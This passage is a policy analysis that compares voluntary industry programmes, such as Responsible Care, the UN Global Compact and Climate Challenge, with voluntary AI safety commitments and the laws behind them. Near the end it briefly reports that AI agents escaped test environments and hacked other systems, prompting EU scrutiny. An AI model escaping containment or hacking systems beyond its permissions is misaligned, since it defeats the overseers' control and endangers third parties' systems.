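Pollution may be an unfair test of a programme that began after an industrial accident. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that membership reduced accidents by 69.3 percent. They counted accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. The rates below come from Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a presentation of the same research:

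| Plants | Accidents per 100 plants a year |
|---|---|
| Non-members, actual | 1.12 |
| Members, actual | 1.59 |
| Members, as the model estimates them | 1.32 |
| Members, as the model estimates them without the programme | 4.31 |

Members had more accidents than non-members, so a simple comparison would have suggested that the programme failed. The estimated benefit of 2.99 accidents per 100 plants depends on the last row, members' accident rate without the programme, which nobody could observe. It implies that members' plants would have had nearly four times as many accidents as non-members' plants. That is a very large difference, even given that members ran larger plants in dirtier industries.

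There are other reasons to doubt the size of the effect. The study included only 304 accidents, and the estimate was significant only at the 10 percent level. When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the estimated reduction fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. That figure may be too low if members' plants were more hazardous in ways not recorded in the data. Both methods showed a reduction, so the programme probably did improve safety.

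Finger and Gamper-Rabindran think companies had more to gain from preventing accidents than from cutting pollution. An accident can destroy a company's plant and raise its insurance bills, and managers can prevent some accidents fairly cheaply by paying more attention to safety. The programme encouraged this by requiring safety audits and the chief executive's signature on a yearly report. Cutting pollution often required expensive new equipment, and the law didn't restrict some of the chemicals, so a company might save nothing by emitting less.

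### Protecting the industry's reputation

The programme also seems to have protected companies from the consequences of one another's accidents. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* examined how 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 affected the share prices of 735 companies with chemical operations. For each accident, it measured how far other companies' shares moved from their expected value over the next five days.

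Before Bhopal, a typical accident cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3 percent of their share value. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, the loss rose to about 1.1 percent. Once the programme existed, the loss was negligible. Barnett and King tested whether concern about Bhopal had simply faded, but the time since the disaster didn't explain the pattern.

The smaller losses came after accidents at member companies. Investors didn't treat other members more favourably than non-members, which suggests that membership hadn't convinced them a company was safer than its rivals. Barnett and King think members instead reassured the public by explaining their risks in advance and responding to accidents together. Companies gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions on advertising and improved its emergency response centre.

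This helps explain why companies might support a programme that didn't reduce their pollution. King and Lenox point out that overfishing directly harms the fishermen who share a fishery, whereas excessive pollution hurts a chemical company mainly by damaging the industry's reputation. An association can protect that reputation by changing public opinion without reducing emissions. The fall in losses doesn't prove that investors were fooled, because an accident at one member would also give them less reason to worry about the others if members really had become safer.

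Non-members were free riding, because they got the same protection without following the codes. A company that cared only about the industry's reputation could have stayed out, so the share-price results can't explain why any particular company joined.

### After outside certification

The association began replacing its original codes in 2002. Terry Yosie, the programme's vice president, told The Duke Chronicle that the association was taking Lenox's research and other criticism seriously, and had introduced a management system and a security programme with outside verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). Chemical Processing's *Responsible Care Meets ISO* reported complaints that the older, optional checks were mainly informal assessments by other industry members and local representatives.

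Under the new rules, outside auditors had to certify companies' headquarters and plants, and members had to send performance data to the association for publication, according to Quality Digest. Certification became mandatory from 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, tested its effect by comparing how emissions changed after that date at members' plants and at other plants. Using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, they found no statistically discernible effect on average.

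Certification didn't clearly reduce accidents either. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic made a similar comparison for 1,136 plants over the same years and found no statistically significant effect.

These studies measure what certification added for companies already in the programme, not the effect of the whole programme. Some members may have improved between 2002 and 2005 to prepare for their audits, which would make the change after 2005 look smaller. Like the older checks, the new audits covered a company's management system, not how much it polluted. If membership had already prevented many accidents, as Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated, certification had fewer left to prevent.

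Without data on non-members, we can't tell from the association's recent figures what the programme did. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) reported a 2 percent rise in members' hazardous air pollutants since 2017, alongside a 14 percent increase in the number of plants reporting them. The 2025 edition reported a 6 percent fall since 2017.

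3E's *The American Chemistry Council reports banner year for Responsible Care program* describes members as three times safer than chemical companies outside the association. In the data for 1988 to 2001, members had more serious accidents than non-members. Members may have become much safer since then, but the two comparisons may also measure safety differently, and the membership may have changed.

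### What carries over to AI

The chemical studies show why it is risky to judge AI commitments by how much signers improve. Members of Responsible Care cut their pollution per employee more than four times as fast as non-members, but the programme probably caused none of those cuts. If the companies that signed at Seoul publish better safety tests every year, the reason could be their models' growing abilities or new laws, just as air-pollution rules caused some of the chemical industry's cuts.

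Researchers could discover this about chemical companies only because the law required members and non-members to report the same kinds of emissions. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be "almost impossible" in many other industries, and AI is one of them. No law made AI companies report a common measure of safety before July 2023, and the later scores from Wang and colleagues depend on what each company chose to publish. AI also has no accepted equivalent of the toxicity weights, so researchers would have to decide how to weigh a stolen model against one that helps a novice make a pathogen.

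Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's method would also be hard to apply to AI. It needs many companies with different reasons for joining that don't affect their safety practices. An invitation to lunch at the White House, which helped determine who signed the 2026 Accord, is a similar reason, but officials didn't choose the guests at random. Even if they had, a handful of signers would be far too few.

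The difference between accidents and pollution may be the most useful finding for AI, because it suggests that voluntary commitments work better where a failure would hurt the company itself. A company whose model weights are stolen loses a valuable asset, so a promise to guard them might change its behaviour more than a promise to prevent harms mostly to other people. The low White House scores for guarding model weights don't refute this, because they measured what companies disclosed.

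Testing the idea would require signers and non-signers to report the same things, such as thefts of model weights and serious harms involving their models. Reporting would also have to start before companies signed the next set of commitments. King and Lenox could compare progress before and after 1990 only because the emissions data began in 1987.

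## What the UN Global Compact and Climate Challenge show about levels and timing

The UN Global Compact, whose members pledge to follow ten principles of responsible business, sorted members into three levels from 2011 until 2023. This makes it a closer parallel to tiered AI commitments than Responsible Care, which had the same requirements for every member. However, a company's level in the Compact depended on what it reported, not on how it behaved.

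### An easy programme to join

The Compact began in July 2000 with nine principles and added a tenth, on corruption, in 2004. The UN Global Compact's *Progress Report 2019* (2019) lists all ten, none of which sets a specific target for companies to meet. Companies should respect human rights and avoid complicity in abuses. They should accept trade unions and collective bargaining, and help to end forced labour, child labour and discrimination at work. They should take a precautionary approach to the environment, promote environmental responsibility and spread cleaner technology. They should work against corruption, including extortion and bribery.

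A company joins the Compact by sending a letter of support from its chief executive. It must then publish an annual report, called a Communication on Progress, that repeats this support and describes what the company has done. Berliner and Prakash (2014), in *“Bluewashing” the Firm?*, note that the Compact doesn't verify these reports. Critics accuse some members of "bluewashing", which means using their association with the UN, whose flag is blue, to distract people from a poor record.

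The founders of the UN Global Compact deliberately made it easy to join. John Ruggie, the main thinker behind the Compact, described its core as "a learning forum" and hoped that good practices would drive out bad ones. Georg Kell, then its executive director, said in 2010 that it kept the entry barrier low so that companies with serious problems could join, learn and improve. The Compact therefore invited the weak performers that a stricter programme would try to keep out. By its own standards, new members can have poor records as long as they improve after joining.

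Ten years after the Global Compact began, UN inspectors criticised its lack of adequate entry criteria and effective monitoring, and warned of the risk to the UN's reputation.

### Learner, Active and Advanced

The Compact announced its levels in January 2011, in the UN Global Compact's *Number of Expelled Companies Reaches 2,000 as Global Compact Strengthens Disclosure Framework*. It hoped they would help inexperienced companies report better and give experienced ones a reason to keep improving. Under the original plan, described in TriplePundit's *Compact opts for new tiered reporting regime*, companies could choose their own level. Beginners would fill in a template, and the most ambitious would answer a questionnaire about how they had carried out the principles. In practice, the levels worked like this:

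| Level | What it meant |
|---|---|
| Learner | The report fell short of the minimum. A company could have this status only once, for 12 months |
| Active | The company reported on time and met all the minimum requirements |
| Advanced | The company also reported on a wider range of governance and management practices |

The UN Global Compact's reporting rules let companies declare themselves Advanced, but few did. The UN Global Compact said that 3,404 companies owed a report in the first half of 2014 and 2,423 submitted one. Of those reports, 198 were Advanced (8 percent), 1,930 were Active (80 percent) and 295 were Learner (12 percent). The UN Global Compact (2015) announced that another 197 companies reached the Advanced level in the second half and that it expelled 657 companies over the whole year, more than reached the top level. The share at the top level was still small in 2021, when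 the car-rental company Europcar said that only 11 percent of companies had reached it, according to Auto Rental News' *Europcar Mobility Group Achieves the UN Global Compact 'Advanced' Level* (2021).

If the Advanced label had been both easy to get and valuable, most companies would have claimed it, including careless ones. Most didn't, so either the extra reporting was too much work for them or customers cared too little about the label. Neither explanation implies that Advanced companies were more careful. By 2021 the level had 21 criteria, and a multinational with its own sustainability department could write about all of them far more easily than a small manufacturer could.

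The Compact dropped its levels in 2023, when it replaced free-form reports with a standard online questionnaire. Its *Are there any differentiation "Levels" within the CoP?* says levels may return once staff better understand the new data. They hadn't returned by 2026, when the Compact's *Communication on Progress Questionnaire* still ruled out any scoring or ranking. The Compact recommends that companies have an outsider check their answers but doesn't require it.

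Outsiders may not have lost much when the levels were dropped. When members all answer the same questions, a customer or researcher can compare two companies directly, which was harder when each wrote its own report. The UN Global Compact presents this as an advantage because companies can see how they compare with competitors. AI companies that file Hiroshima reports also answer the same questions and receive no grade. Outsiders could use the answers to rank the companies, but they would have to trust what the companies reported.

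### Who the Compact removed

The UN Global Compact removes companies for failing to report, whatever their conduct. In its early years, a company could go four years after joining without submitting anything. Under the current rules, the Compact removes a company on 1 January if it hasn't reported by 31 December, and publishes its name.

The Compact had expelled 2,000 companies by January 2011 and 3,123 by February 2012, according to the UN Global Compact (2012). By 2019 the total was 9,134, nearly as many as the roughly 10,000 companies that then belonged. The UN Global Compact's *Delisted Participants* listed 20,671 names in June 2026, but these include organisations other than businesses and cover every reason for removal. The Compact has kept growing because new members join faster than others are removed, and it now has more than 20,000 companies, according to Consultancy.eu's *Submitting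 the Communication on Progress to the UNGC* (2026).

Small and medium-sized companies made up 88 percent of the companies the UN Global Compact expelled in the first half of 2015 (UN Global Compact, 2015) and 78 percent in the first half of 2017 (UN Global Compact, 2017). In 2019, companies with fewer than 250 employees made up about 56 percent of the membership. Many of the companies expelled in the first ten years came from developing countries, and in 2010 the Compact suspended removals there for a year, sparing 347 companies.

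The threat of removal therefore seems to have sorted companies by their ability or willingness to do paperwork. A large polluter with a communications department can file a report every year and stay. Such a company would find it harder to comply with the chemical distributors' rule that members may not refuse an outside review.

Removing companies could make the remaining members look more careful than the original group, as departures from the EU Code could. Berliner and Prakash avoided this by still counting four expelled companies as members.

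### Whether US members improved

Berliner and Prakash studied 2,950 publicly traded US companies from 2000 to 2010. Only 42 of them belonged to the Compact, so the findings are based on a small group. The data also end just before the Compact introduced levels, so they can't show whether Advanced members behaved better than the rest.

The study uses KLD ratings, in which analysts record whether a company has certain strengths and certain problems, called concerns. Strengths include recycling, a human rights policy and work on clean energy, which even covers acknowledging that climate change affects the company's operations. Concerns include hazardous waste, heavy emissions and major controversies over working conditions at suppliers. Berliner and Prakash treat strengths as fairly cheap to acquire and concerns as expensive to remove. They cite Chatterji, Levine and Toffel, who found that environmental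 concerns were related to companies' pollution and compliance with regulations, but environmental strengths were not.

The companies that joined already had more strengths and more concerns than other companies. To allow for this, Berliner and Prakash compared how members' ratings changed after joining with how non-members' ratings changed over the same years.

This comparison is still biased if the companies that joined were already changing differently from those that did not. Berliner and Prakash therefore also matched each member with five non-members that had similar sales and profits. In another test, they used instrumental variables based on how many other companies in the same sector had joined, in the US and in seven other countries, because companies tend to copy their peers.

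All of these methods gave the same unflattering pattern. The table shows how much higher members' ratings were, in standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings normally vary between companies):

| Method | Strengths | Concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Members compared with non-members in the same year | 2.43 | 1.45 |
| Changes after joining compared with non-members' changes | 1.45 | 0.71 |
| The same, with matched non-members | 0.96 | 0.49 |
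| Joining predicted from other companies' decisions | 5.08 | 3.53 |

About half of the original gap in concerns disappears when the analysis is limited to changes after joining, so that half existed before companies joined. The remaining effect is about one extra strength per member and one extra concern for every two members. Berliner and Prakash conclude that members took cheap, visible steps and neglected the expensive ones.

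The estimates in the last row are too large to take literally, since they imply two or three extra concerns per member. A likely explanation is that companies in a troubled sector join at around the same time. If mining companies face more and more disputes over land, many of them may join the Compact for protection while their number of concerns rises for reasons unrelated to joining.

An oil company that plans to drill in a country with a record of abuses might join the Global Compact first because it expects criticism. The concerns recorded in its ratings would then rise, even though joining didn't cause them. Members may also attract more attention from campaigners, and therefore from the analysts who compile the ratings. Berliner and Prakash tested for this and found that analysts seemed to examine members' strengths more closely, but not their concerns. However, their test couldn't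 account for lasting differences between companies.

The study is therefore stronger evidence that members didn't improve on expensive matters than that joining made them worse. Because it sampled large US companies, it provides little evidence about the thousands of small members elsewhere.

### Why other studies look better

Some research is more favourable to the Compact. According to Berliner and Prakash, a 2010 study by Bernhagen and Mitchell of the world's 2,000 largest companies found that members were more likely to have internal human rights policies and to appear on a list of the 100 most sustainable corporations. EcoVadis' *A Comparison of CSR Performance of the UN Global Compact Signatories* (2019) found that members had higher sustainability scores on average. EcoVadis, which sells such ratings, cautions that taking part doesn't produce good performance "in and of itself".

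The favourable studies partly measured different things. A human rights policy would count as a strength in the KLD ratings, and Berliner and Prakash also found that members had more strengths. The two studies conflict only if we assume that companies with a policy also treat people better.

The studies also differ in how they handle selection. Berliner and Prakash point out that Bernhagen and Mitchell compared members with non-members without allowing for the reasons companies join. Their own data show how much this matters. Comparing only strengths, and only within the same year, puts members 2.43 standard deviations ahead of non-members and could make the Compact look like a great success.

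Members' own answers to the Compact's 2019 survey fit this explanation. Of the companies that replied, 91 percent had a policy on the principles, 53 percent trained their staff in them and 27 percent included them in contracts with suppliers. On the environment, 94 percent had policies or practices, but only 36 percent reported their emissions. The survey didn't cover non-members, so it can't show what membership changed, but it suggests that companies adopt a policy much more readily than they apply it in their daily business.

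Scores for AI companies could mislead in the same way. Wang and colleagues gave points for published practices and deducted none for conduct that contradicted them, so their indicators are closer to strengths than to concerns. If a signer published more policies and also caused more harm, its score would still rise.

### Early and late joiners in Climate Challenge

The Compact studies treat all members the same, regardless of when they joined. *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2009) separates early joiners from late ones in Climate Challenge, a programme that the US Department of Energy ran with electric utilities from 1995 to 2000 to limit greenhouse gas emissions.

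The utilities wanted to avoid regulation. In 1993 President Clinton had promised to bring US emissions back to their 1990 level by 2000, and the administration was considering tradable emission permits. The department openly suggested that a successful voluntary effort might make a law unnecessary. Each utility chose its own target and reported its progress every year, but faced no penalty for missing the target or leaving the program.

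The study covers 132 large utilities. The 62 early joiners signed in March 1995, at a ceremony attended by Vice President Al Gore, after helping to negotiate the rules for more than a year. Another 21 joined between late 1995 and 1998, and 49 stayed out. The groups differed before they joined as well as afterwards:

| | Early joiners | Late joiners |
|---|---|---|
| Political pressure | More than late joiners or non-participants | Similar to non-participants |
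| Membership of the main trade association | More likely than in either other group | Similar to non-participants |
| Among the four largest sellers in their state | More likely than in either other group | Similar to non-participants |
| Spending on air pollution controls | More than either other group | Less than non-participants |
| Carbon dioxide per unit of electricity, 1996 to 2000 | Lower than non-participants | No clear difference from non-participants |

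Delmas and Montes-Sancho measured political pressure partly by how often a state's members of Congress voted for environmental laws. Utilities under heavy pressure had the most to gain from preventing regulation, and those that had already spent money on cleaner equipment wanted credit for it in any future permit system.

Utilities that joined the Climate Challenge late had different reasons to sign from those that joined early. Nine months after the signing ceremony, a campaign group put the utility Virginia Power on a list of the country's worst polluters, partly because it hadn't joined. Signing was an easy way to avoid this kind of criticism. By October 1996, the Department of Energy was announcing that participants had promised cuts equal to almost half of what the US had pledged at the 1992 environmental summit. A utility that joined after that could expect the programme to look successful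 without its help.

Delmas and Montes-Sancho call the late joiners' cooperation symbolic because they joined the programme without reducing emissions more than utilities that stayed out. "Symbolic" here describes the result, not what managers intended.

An average for all participants would have hidden the difference between early and late joiners. Delmas and Montes-Sancho found that early joiners cut emissions by 14.1 percent relative to non-participants, but the figure for both groups together was 1.6 percent and wasn't statistically significant. An earlier study by Welch and colleagues, which covered 1995 to 1997 and didn't separate the groups, also found no significant effect.

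The size of the early joiners' cut is doubtful, though. In the paper's example, a utility emits 0.69 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, the US average in 1996, and joining early cuts this to 0.204 tons by 2000. That is a 70 percent fall, not 14.1 percent, and few utilities could manage it in four years. The finding that early joiners did better is more credible than either percentage.

### How much of the difference came from joining

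Delmas and Montes-Sancho tried to correct for selection. They first estimated how likely each utility was to join early, join late or stay out, based on political pressure, size, trade-association membership and similar factors. They then used these probabilities, instead of the utilities' actual choices, to explain emissions.

This correction works only if political pressure affects emissions solely by persuading utilities to join. But a utility in a state with strong environmental politics might burn less coal even without joining. The programme's estimated effect would then include cuts that the state's politics had caused. The second step adjusts for spending on pollution controls and reliance on fossil fuels but not for each utility's emissions before the programme, and early joiners might already have been cleaner.

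The evidence on late joiners is thin because there were only 21 of them. Their estimate is 0.19 tons per megawatt-hour above non-participants, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.24 tons below to 0.63 tons above. Late joiners could therefore have made a cut perhaps half as large as the estimate for early joiners without the study detecting it.

The evidence on late joiners is firmer. Late joiners had spent less on pollution controls than the utilities that stayed out, as the shield view predicts, while early joiners had spent more, as the screening view predicts. A single programme can therefore attract careful companies first and careless ones later, once the careful ones have made membership respectable. Signing may thus become a weaker sign of a careful company each year, even though the text of the commitment stays the same.

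This is a problem for governments that recruit famous companies first and hope others will follow. Delmas and Montes-Sancho warn that followers may sign without doing the work. They suggest several levels of membership based on performance, like those of the LEED certificates for green buildings. The Global Compact's levels wouldn't have separated out these companies, since a late joiner could have declared itself Advanced by writing a thorough report.

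### The early and late White House signers

The White House commitments seem to follow the same pattern, since the companies that signed in July 2023 later scored well above those that signed in September. The July group also resembled the early utilities in that it included the best-known developers, which had the most to fear from a new law, and most of its members soon belonged to the same industry association.

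But the September signers differ from the utilities that joined Climate Challenge late. They signed less than eight weeks after the first group, before anyone could have called the commitments a success. The White House also influenced the order by deciding which companies to bring in first, whereas any utility could have signed Climate Challenge at the start. A September signature therefore doesn't show that a company waited to see whether it could join with little effort.

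Apple is a better example of a late joiner. It signed a year after the first group and received the lowest score of all 16 signers. That fits the Climate Challenge result, but Apple is only one company, and it signed only about five months before the end of 2024, the cutoff for the evidence used in scoring.

The AI data lack most of what made the Climate Challenge comparison possible. Delmas and Montes-Sancho had figures for 49 utilities that never joined, several years of results for all three groups, and data on what utilities had spent on pollution controls before signing. Wang and colleagues had no scores for non-signers and no earlier scores for signers, so the September companies may have been just as far behind before they signed.

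The utilities' success could also be measured in tons of carbon dioxide, a common unit that didn't depend on the programme's wording. The AI scores depend partly on how well the promises suited each company's business.

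## Whether checks, penalties and legal backing make signing matter

Each of the three views may be right under different rules. If joining takes real work that outsiders verify, signing should identify careful companies. If nobody checks, weak performers can sign to look better than they are. If a regulator already monitors companies and can punish violations, signing might change what they do. The evidence supports parts of this, but also shows that penalties can lead people to promise less.

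### Promises under a regulator's eye

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied when companies that promise to police themselves follow through. They used data from 1993 to 2003 on US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act to examine whether compliance improved after facilities made this promise. Facilities made the promise through the Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy, which reduces penalties for companies that look for their own violations, report them promptly and fix them.

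Facilities were more likely to keep their promises if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely if they had promised under an explicit threat of sanctions. Regulators can watch a facility whether or not it promises anything, so surveillance makes neglect riskier without rewarding an empty promise. A direct threat also puts pressure on a company, but it gives even an unwilling one a reason to promise, because promising may make the threat go away.

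Facilities with poor compliance records were also less likely to follow through on their promises, which suggests that such promises work worst for the companies that most need to improve. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement. Factories that joined ISO 14001 seemed to comply better after joining, but regulators were already enforcing the air pollution laws there too.

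US officials have so far given AI companies more threats than routine inspections. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Trump administration's AI task force told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". If AI companies behave like the factories Short and Toffel studied, they will keep promises made in response to such warnings less reliably than promises made freely under steady supervision. The comparison is loose, though, because the Clean Air Act gave inspectors definite rules to enforce, and few such rules exist for AI.

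### Fines on promises people choose themselves

Penalties do little good if the promise is weak. *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment* (Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim, 2025) tested pledges, fines and peer ratings on 371 participants recruited at the National University of Singapore. They played online in groups of three for 18 rounds. In each round, each player chose to produce 0 to 40 units and earned 12 per unit unless a disaster wiped out their earnings. The chance of disaster was (the group's total production ÷ 100)², so a group that produced 50 units faced a 25 percent chance.

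A group of three does best if each member produces 19.2 units, which gives each expected earnings of about 154 a round. If one member alone raised production to 33.5, that member would expect about 194 and the other two about 111 each. If all three act in their own interest, each produces 25.8 and expects about 124.

After three rounds, most groups got new rules. In the pledge groups, participants proposed limits for themselves every three rounds, voted on the whole set, and then each decided whether to join the agreement. Some of these groups also fined members 8 for each unit above their limit and divided the money among everyone who had joined. In three of the six versions of the game, participants rated one another after each round, and a charity planted a tree in the name of each group's top-rated member.

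| Rules | Average production | Joined (%) | Joiners' pledges below their earlier production (%) | Joiners' choices within the pledge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 23.5 | – | – | – |
| Ratings only | 23.2 | – | – | – |
| Pledges | 23.6 | 85 | 33 | 90 |
| Pledges and ratings | 23.5 | 89 | 16 | 94 |
| Pledges and fines | 24.0 | 80 | 19 | 98 |
| Pledges, fines and ratings | 23.6 | 67 | 13 | 96 |

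None of the rules reduced production. Most participants joined and kept their pledges, but most pledges didn't require them to produce less than before. Fines improved compliance, but participants could avoid them by pledging little or staying out. In the table, ratings also appeared to make pledges less ambitious, and adding fines to ratings appeared to discourage people from joining, but neither difference remains statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

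In Del Ponte and colleagues' experiment, groups that could make agreements produced as much as groups that couldn't. Yet joiners produced less than non-joiners, even after the researchers allowed for what each person had produced in the first three rounds. Comparing only joiners with non-joiners would therefore have wrongly suggested that agreements reduced total production. Joiners may have been people who would have cut back anyway, or non-joiners may have produced more because the others were holding back.

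Participants gave lower ratings to people who produced more, but low ratings didn't lead anyone to cut production. This is discouraging for safety rankings such as the Future of Life Institute's, although a company should care more about losing a customer than a student does about losing a tree.

The participants played for about half an hour and earned an average of 10.70 Singapore dollars, so the experiment can't show how large these effects would be among companies. But any company that writes its own commitments can also avoid a penalty by promising little. Del Ponte and colleagues also describe experiments with better results. Cherry and McEvoy found that people contributed more to a shared good when an agreement took effect only if everyone joined and the penalties were high enough. Schmidt and Ockenfels found that a single commitment for the whole group worked better than commitments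 that each person chose. Seoul signers might therefore do more if they all had the same risk thresholds.

### Many members or strict duties

Voluntary regimes can usually attract more members by requiring less of them. *Strategic delegation in the formation of modest international environmental agreements* (Spycher and Winkler, 2022) builds on a 2008 model by Finus and Maus in which weaker agreements often achieve more because more countries join.

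A simplified version with ten identical AI companies shows how this can happen. Each unit of a company's safety effort is worth 1 to every company, because an accident anywhere damages the whole industry. Effort costs a company half the square of the number of units, so a company that considers only itself puts in 1 unit. Members of a strict agreement choose the effort that is best for the members as a group, so if three companies join, each puts in 3 units. A fourth company would have a net benefit of 14 if it joined and 15.5 if it stayed out and still benefited from the others' effort, so it stays out.

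If members have to take account of only 35 percent of their combined benefit, all ten companies join, and each makes an effort of 3.5. None gains by leaving, because the others would then do less.

| Agreement | Members | Effort per member | Total effort of all ten companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 10 |
| Strict | 3 | 3 | 16 |
| Weak | 10 | 3.5 | 35 |
| Strict, if all ten had to join | 10 | 10 | 100 |

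The weak agreement achieves more than twice as much as the strict one, but only about a third of what a strict agreement would achieve if everyone had to join.

These figures assume that members do what they agreed to. Spycher and Winkler point out that each member would gain by doing less, and they add a system of tradable permits and refunds to make compliance worthwhile. AI commitments have no such system. If members of the weak agreement stopped making any extra effort, the total would fall to 10, the same as if they had never signed.

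In Spycher and Winkler's model, the trade-off between breadth and strictness can disappear if governments appoint their representatives before those representatives decide whether to join. A government that expects to be in a weak agreement can appoint someone who cares more about environmental damage than it does, so that the other members take more account of the harm to its country. An AI company's board could also give release decisions to someone more cautious than itself, but rivals wouldn't have to become more careful in response.

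Total effort may also be the wrong measure for AI. If one careless company can cause a catastrophe, a strict agreement among three careful companies out of ten does nothing about the other seven. A weak agreement that all ten sign would cover the careless company but might not require enough of it.

### Whether tiers help

Tiers could ease the trade-off by requiring a little of every company and more of the willing ones, but they can also give a careful company an easier option. Suppose joining a strict regime gives a company a reputational benefit of 3 and a compliance burden of 2, for a net gain of 1. If the organisers add a lower tier with a benefit of 2 and a burden of 0.5, the company's net gain rises to 1.5 if it moves down. The regime may then have more members while its most careful member does less.

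If outsiders gave less credit for the lower tier, say 1.4, moving down would leave the company with 0.9, so it would stay in the strict tier. Tiers therefore work only if customers, journalists and regulators notice which tier a company is in. That may be one reason so few members of the UN Global Compact reached its Advanced level.

According to the European Commission, a company that opts out of a chapter of the EU Code can't use the Code to show that it complies with that part of the law. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it can't use the Code to show that it complies with the transparency or copyright rules. A news report that says only that xAI signed the Code leaves out this limit.

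### The EU Code and the law behind it

Companies have the same duties under the AI Act whether or not they sign the Code. Signing gives them an easier way to show that they meet Article 53, which covers general-purpose models, and Article 55, which covers the most advanced ones. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, has to show the Commission's AI Office in some other way that it complies.

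The gap between signers and non-signers could therefore be small even if the law and the Code had worked. In the earlier example, signers scored 70 and non-signers 40. If the law raised non-signers to 65 and signers to 75, the gap would shrink from 30 points to 10 even though both groups had improved.

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million.

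The first investigations may concern companies that signed the Code. On 4 December 2026, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, because their AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Signing has evidently not protected them from scrutiny. Meta, which refused to sign, has disclosed a similar incident, so the Commission's handling of the three companies could show whether it is more lenient with signers. But the cases may differ in seriousness, and some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing.

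Outsiders can learn more from enforcement than from the list of signers. A formal investigation or a fine would show that officials with access to internal documents had found something to worry about. But much of what companies send the AI Office stays private, so a lack of penalties wouldn't show that a company had kept its promises.

### The Accord's deadlines

No law requires companies to keep the promises in the White House Accord. Mascellino describes the accord's four layers of control. First, companies monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, during training and deployment. This includes watching for cyber, biological and chemical risks and making sure models don't hack into other systems. Second, an internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. Third, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. Fourth,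 an independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved.

The Accord originally had no dates. On 3 December 2026 the six signers agreed to the following, according to Stan:

| What each company agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce when it will introduce technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
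| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to have a board committee meet and review its compliance | 31 January 2027 |

Companies commit only to "aim" to hold the board meeting, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Companies have to hire them a month before having to set any standards for them to check. A good auditor could use that month to argue for stricter standards, but a company could also use it to find out what its auditor will accept.

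Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that companies face no penalty for missing a deadline. But the dates make the Accord easier to check. From 1 January, journalists can ask each signer who its auditor is and where it has published its timetable. They may not find out what the auditor concludes, because the Accord has auditors report to the board and sets no deadline for publishing their findings.

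A board committee can affect a company's decisions without the public knowing. OpenAI's safety committee twice formally asked the company to delay a model, and its requests for more information delayed others, according to testimony quoted in Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026). The campaign group, which doubts that OpenAI's nonprofit is independent enough, says these delays became public in a trial. OpenAI had a safety committee long before it signed the Accord, so it can probably keep this promise without changing much.

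Companies also have legal reasons to adopt similar controls without signing. On the day the signers agreed to the deadlines, the US Justice Department announced guidance for prosecutors assessing compliance programmes at companies that develop or use AI. Officials emphasised controls on AI agents and independent testing, according to EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (2026). Microsoft and Amazon therefore share some of the six signers' reasons to act. The guidance is more like the background pressure that helped in Short and Toffel's study than a threat meant to make a company sign.

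### State laws that turn promises into duties

Three US states have made parts of the voluntary commitments compulsory for large developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and protects whistleblowers. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). An Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require yearly independent audits, which no other state required when Illinois passed it, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

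Under SB 53, California can also seek up to $1 million for each violation if a company doesn't follow its published framework. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days, so an unannounced revision like Meta's in early 2025 could now break the law.

But companies still write the frameworks, so they can reduce the risk of a penalty by promising less, as participants did in the climate experiment. Anthropic dropped its duty to pause in February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect. The law was probably not the main reason, because Anthropic blamed competition, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already loosened their frameworks in 2025. But company lawyers will now have a reason to object to any firm promise to halt.

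The fines are also small for these companies. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest developer that New York's law covers, and a far smaller share for Google. A company may care more about the lawsuits and bad publicity that would follow a violation.

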